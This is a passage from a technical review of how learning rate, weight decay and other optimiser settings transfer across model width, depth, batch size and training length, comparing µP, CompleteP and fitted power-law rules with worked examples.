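The table is incomplete because the large model will also train on more data. At 20 tokens per parameter, counting the embedding and output layers, the proxy trains on about 0.55 billion tokens and the target on about 36 billion, or 66 times as many. The batch-size formula that Dey and colleagues used would raise the batch from 32 sequences to about 800, a factor of 25. The target therefore takes about 2.7 times as many steps.

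µP and its extensions to depth have no rule for these changes, because their theory assumes a fixed number of steps and training examples. Dey and colleagues say that batch size, gradient clipping and mixture-of-experts models need more theory, and that growing the data together with the network is theoretically challenging. Even so, the base learning rate stayed the same in their own sweeps.

*Tensor Programs V* found that settings roughly transferred across batch size, sequence length and training time in its small Wikitext-2 models, without any correction. It cited an earlier formula under which the best learning rate levels off once batches are large. Later experiments over wider ranges found that the best learning rate does change.

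#### The square-root rule for batch size

Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive their batch rule from a simplified version of AdamW. Suppose each measured gradient is the true gradient g plus random noise of size σ, and the noise is much larger than g. Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, which is then about σ. Over k steps, three things happen to the weights:

- the true gradient moves them by an amount proportional to kη/σ
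- weight decay shrinks them by a fraction of about kηλ
- the noise scatters them by about η√k.

If the batch becomes κ times larger and the total data stays the same, k falls by a factor of κ and σ falls by a factor of √κ. All three quantities stay fixed if η and λ both rise by a factor of √κ. With a batch four times larger, for example, the learning rate and the weight decay both double. In the original form of AdamW, which does not multiply λ by η, λ has to rise fourfold. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that this greater sensitivity is one reason the PyTorch form became more popular.

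In tests with three random seeds per setting, the best learning rate and weight decay transferred across batch sizes with the rule and drifted without it. The rule should fail for very large batches, where each step is too big for the argument to hold.

#### Training for longer

When Mlodozeniec and colleagues held the batch size fixed and trained for κ times as many steps, the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√κ. They explain this with the same three quantities. Their hypothesis is that extra data should only reduce the noise, leaving the other terms as they were. The simplest way to do this is to put all of the extra data into larger batches, with the same number of steps and the same learning rate, and in their test the best rate then barely moved. The batch rule converts the result to any other batch size. If the data grow by a factor D and the batch by a factor B, the full adjustment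 is:

| Setting | Multiply by | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | √(B/D) | 0.61 |
| Weight decay | √(B/D) | 0.61 |
| Adam's ε | √(D/B) | 1.63 |
| 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ | B/D | 0.38 |

β₁ and β₂ control how quickly past gradients fade from Adam's running averages. If they are 0.9 and 0.95 in the shorter run, they become about 0.96 and 0.98 in the longer one, so Adam averages over more steps. Under CompleteP, the learning rate inside the blocks becomes 0.00030 instead of 0.00049.

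Others also find that the best rate falls in longer runs, but more slowly. Shigida and colleagues found that it scales with the number of tokens to the power −1/3 and judged an exponent of −1/2 too steep. The table lists recent estimates of the exponent at a fixed batch size.

| Source | Optimiser and schedule | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | AdamW, cosine | −1/2 |
| Shigida and colleagues | Adam without weight decay, cosine, normalised transformer | −1/3 |
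| *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* | MuonH | −0.32 |
| Zhou and colleagues | AdamW, constant rate after warmup | −0.35 |

The MuonH estimate comes from a single 208-million-parameter model that the researchers trained on between 10 and 166 billion tokens, with eight learning rates on a fine grid. When they left out one point at a time and predicted it from the others, the average error was 1.5%. They note that an earlier study of AdamW also found an exponent of 0.32, and suggest that it may not depend on the optimiser. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses a cube-root rule for a mixture-of-experts model too, after training it for 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps.

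The evidence therefore favours an exponent near −1/3, although no accepted theory predicts it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the earlier AdamW study found values from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on model size, which is consistent with both rules. Their full rule changes Adam's averaging and weight decay as well as the learning rate, and they caution that the result may be specific to their cosine schedule.

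In the worked example, the square-root rule lowers the learning rate by 39%. Using the square-root rule for batch size but the cube-root rule for tokens would instead raise it by 23%. The resulting learning rates differ by a factor of two.

#### A transfer along every axis at once

Mlodozeniec and colleagues applied all these rules together to transfer settings from their 50-million-parameter proxy, trained on 1.6 billion tokens, to a 1.3-billion-parameter target trained on 26 billion. They give the increase in compute as about 600-fold in one place and 420-fold in another. The second figure matches the growth in parameters multiplied by the growth in tokens.

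The researchers transferred a single set of global settings and also the separate settings for each kind of component. Some of the separate settings also varied with depth, and the third of 12 layers has no obvious counterpart in a model with 32. The researchers therefore interpolated by relative position, so the layer a quarter of the way through the large model got the setting used a quarter of the way through the small one. The large model trained successfully with both sets, and the separate settings kept part of their advantage. Since the researchers could not sweep the settings again at the larger size, the experiment doesn't show how close either set was to the best one.

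Even so, searching for hyperparameters on the small model was hard. Training failed abruptly above certain learning rates, and this limit depended on several components at once. Random search over wide ranges mostly produced failed runs, so the researchers searched near settings that already worked.

Short runs are also unreliable guides to the best learning rate schedule. Mlodozeniec and colleagues divided 1.2 billion tokens of training into 16 intervals and let the learning rate stay the same or drop at the end of each one. Among 4,842 such schedules, the best one for a short run never matched the opening part of the best one for a longer run. A high rate makes faster progress early, but a low rate at the end gives a lower final loss, so the best schedule depends on when training will stop.

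### Forecasts from badly tuned models

To forecast the loss of a large model, researchers usually train several smaller ones, fit a power law to loss against compute, and extrapolate. A power law with a small exponent means the loss falls by the same modest percentage each time compute grows tenfold. The forecast depends on how well the smaller models are tuned. If the best hyperparameters change with size and nobody adjusts for it, the larger models in the fit do worse than they should, and the fitted curve is too flat.

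For example, suppose that well-tuned models reach losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.43 as compute grows tenfold each time. The next model should reach 2.19. If poor transfer raises the second loss by 0.03 and the third by 0.08, the fitted line predicts 2.29 and implies that reaching 2.19 takes more than three times as much compute as it does. All three measurements could still lie close to the fitted line, so the plot would not reveal the error.

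Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared scaling laws fitted to models trained with and without their rule for training length. The models that followed the rule gave a lower floor, which is the loss the formula approaches with unlimited compute.

The error also affects comparisons between methods. In the hypersphere study, the researchers tuned one learning rate at the smallest size and transferred it to every other size. At the largest budget, a strong Muon baseline needed 1.58 times as much compute as their method to reach the same loss. The gap widened steadily with scale, so a test on small models alone would have understated the method's advantage. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transfer, because the two methods also use different optimisers.

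Even when hyperparameters transfer well, an advantage seen in small models may not last in large ones. The same researchers compared several changes to the architecture, training each model at its transferred learning rate. Two of the changes, one in the attention layers and one in the mixture-of-experts layers, improved the loss less as compute grew, although both still made training more stable. A developer who ranked designs using small models could therefore have chosen these two for an improvement in loss that mostly disappears in a large model.

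### How wide and how deep a transformer should be

Conclusions about the best ratio of width to depth, for example, may depend on bad tuning. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many shapes under the standard parametrization, all on the same number of tokens. The best had a width about 100 times its depth, though a broad range of shapes did nearly as well. Dey and colleagues say that many developers have since kept the ratio near 100 as their models grew.

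Dey and colleagues object that such comparisons are unfair to the deeper models, whose settings were wrong for their depth. They make the same objection to a more recent study, which scaled the learning rate with depth, but not every other setting, and concluded that shallow models were best.

To find the best width and depth for a given model size, researchers trained 25 shapes at three sizes, with 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion weights outside the embedding and output layers. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with settings taken from a 2-layer proxy. The best widths and depths under CompleteP were 512 and 16 at the smallest size, 1,024 and 24 at the middle size, and 1,984 and 32 at the largest. The ratio of width to depth rose with size, from 32 to 43 to 62.

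The table compares three parametrizations at the largest size. "Compute saved" is how much less compute the model would need to reach the same loss as under µP, and a negative number means that it would need more.

| Parametrization | Loss, 32 layers | Compute saved | Loss, 179 layers | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µP | 2.302 | 0 | 2.386 | 0 |
| α = 1/2 | 2.326 | −19.6% | 2.417 | −23.7% |
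| CompleteP | 2.286 | 11.8% | 2.330 | 34.4% |

Small differences in loss correspond to large savings in compute because loss falls slowly as compute increases. The reported figures imply an exponent of about 0.056, so a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 12%. At 32 layers, a 0.7% difference in loss corresponds to a saving of 11.8% of the compute.

On five tests of common sense, world knowledge and reading comprehension, CompleteP's average score was 55.2% at 32 layers, compared with 54.3% under µP. At 179 layers the averages were 54.3% and 52.0%, so the 179-layer CompleteP model did as well as the best-shaped µP model.

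µP and CompleteP favoured the same width-to-depth ratio at every size, but because CompleteP transfers better, a poor ratio raised the loss much less. At 1.5 billion weights, a CompleteP model stayed within 1% of the best loss down to a ratio of about 12, while a µP model needed a ratio of at least 39. Deep, narrow models can suit hardware that loads one layer into memory at a time, although they respond more slowly because the layers run in sequence.

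The results partly support the old advice. The best ratio was below 100 at every size, but it rose with size. If that trend continued, the ratio would reach 100 at around 18 billion weights, but three points on a coarse grid of shapes are too few to rely on. The scaling law that converts loss into compute is also based on three points, one for each size. Dey and colleagues used it only to interpolate between them, over a 256-fold range of compute.

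Every model used the learning rate tuned at 2 layers, so the 34.4% mainly measures the harm from failed transfer, not how much better a fully tuned CompleteP model would be.

### Fitting the learning rate instead

Developers can instead leave the parametrization alone and measure how the best learning rate changes. They train models of several sizes on several amounts of data, find the best learning rate for each combination, and fit a formula to the results. Kalra and Barkeshli describe this as one of the two main approaches to the problem, along with µP.

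Zhou and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, compared the two approaches on mixture-of-experts models much larger than those in most transfer studies. They trained four models with 0.55 to 3 billion parameters under the standard initialisation, each at seven learning rates, for about 120 billion tokens. Their schedule keeps the learning rate constant after warmup. The loss partway through a run is then the same as the final loss of a shorter run, so one run covers many training lengths. They fitted a power law to each loss curve, extended it to 500 billion tokens, and arrived at

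best learning rate ∝ P^-0.222 · D^-0.351

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The formula explained about 96% of the variation in the measured optima.

The ratio of width n to depth stayed constant in these models, so P grows roughly as n³ and the formula lowers the single learning rate roughly as n^(-2/3). That is close to the n^(-3/4) that Shigida and colleagues use for hidden layers and less steep than µP's 1/n.

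For the transfer approach, they tuned the learning rate and the initialisation scale on a proxy model with 2 billion parameters. They then scaled the best settings with µP's rules for mixture-of-experts models, a 1/L residual multiplier, and the duration rule from Mlodozeniec and colleagues. They used each approach to choose settings for two target models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and trained these from scratch on 500 billion tokens. For both models, the fitted learning rate gave clearly better results on English and Chinese multiple-choice tests throughout training.

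To look for a reason, they also started from the fitted learning rate and separately tuned the rates of the embedding, output, hidden and routing layers, where the routing layers choose which sub-networks process each token. The best values were all close to the shared one, and a 4-billion-parameter model with separate rates had almost the same loss curve as one with a single rate. This contradicts the idea that a single learning rate leaves some layers undertrained. Mlodozeniec and colleagues did find gains from separate settings, but those gains were already smaller at 1.3 billion parameters than at 50 million.

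This is the most direct evidence that µP-style transfer can lose to a simple fit at large scale, but the experiment tested many rules together. An error in any one of them would hurt the transferred model, and the results can't isolate the effect of each rule. The weight decay rule is one possible source of error. Zhou and colleagues changed weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, while CompleteP raises it as the learning rate falls with width. If they applied their rule to width too, the wide target had much weaker decay than it would under CompleteP. They also compared the approaches by test scores from single runs and did not sweep the learning rate at the target size.

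The 28 runs used to fit the formula took about 90% as much compute as training the 12-billion-parameter target once, counting compute as parameters multiplied by tokens. The proxy search took about the same amount, even if the researchers varied one setting at a time, because their proxy was so large. Transfer saves much more compute with a proxy of 50 million parameters. A fitted formula applies only to the architecture, batch size and schedule that produced it, so changing any of these may require a new set of runs.

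*Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) found a more mixed result for models that learn from records of users' actions. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from about 10 million to 500 million parameters. Under µP, the best learning rate was 0.01 at three sizes and 0.005 at the other. Under their default settings, the best learning rate varied by a factor of five, but the loss was lower than under µP at every size. Other versions of µP showed the same pattern. µP made the learning rate easier to predict for these models, but fitting the learning rate under the default settings would still have given better results.

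An engineer can combine the two approaches by using scaling rules to remove most of the drift, then fitting the drift that remains at two or three intermediate sizes. Most studies already treat training length this way, adding an empirically fitted exponent of −1/3 to µP's theoretical rules.

### What developers disclose

Developers of the largest models say little about how they choose hyperparameters. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) is one of the few public statements. It announced MetaP, a technique for setting hyperparameters such as each layer's learning rate and initialisation scale. According to Meta, the chosen values transfer well across width, depth, batch size and the number of training tokens.

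Complete(d)P, the recipe from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, covered the same axes eight months later. But Meta gave no formulas, proxy sizes or sweeps, so outsiders can't tell which residual multiplier it used or how it handled training length. Meta's statement shows that a large developer relied on transfer in practice, but it doesn't help settle any of the disputes about the rules.

The published experiments are also far smaller than the largest models. Meta described a Llama 4 model called Behemoth, then still in training, with nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active for any one token. It said the training data for the Llama 4 models exceeded 30 trillion tokens. The largest model in the depth sweeps by Shigida and colleagues has 2.55 billion parameters, and the largest in the hypersphere study has 13.3 billion in total. The longest run behind the 0.32 exponent used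 166 billion tokens. At 30 trillion tokens, learning rates extrapolated from that run with the square-root and cube-root rules would differ by a factor of about 2.4.

Shigida and Gromov worked on νGPT at Meta. In a paper with Hanin, published a year after the Llama 4 announcement, they note that no well-tested theory predicts how the learning rate should change with training length.
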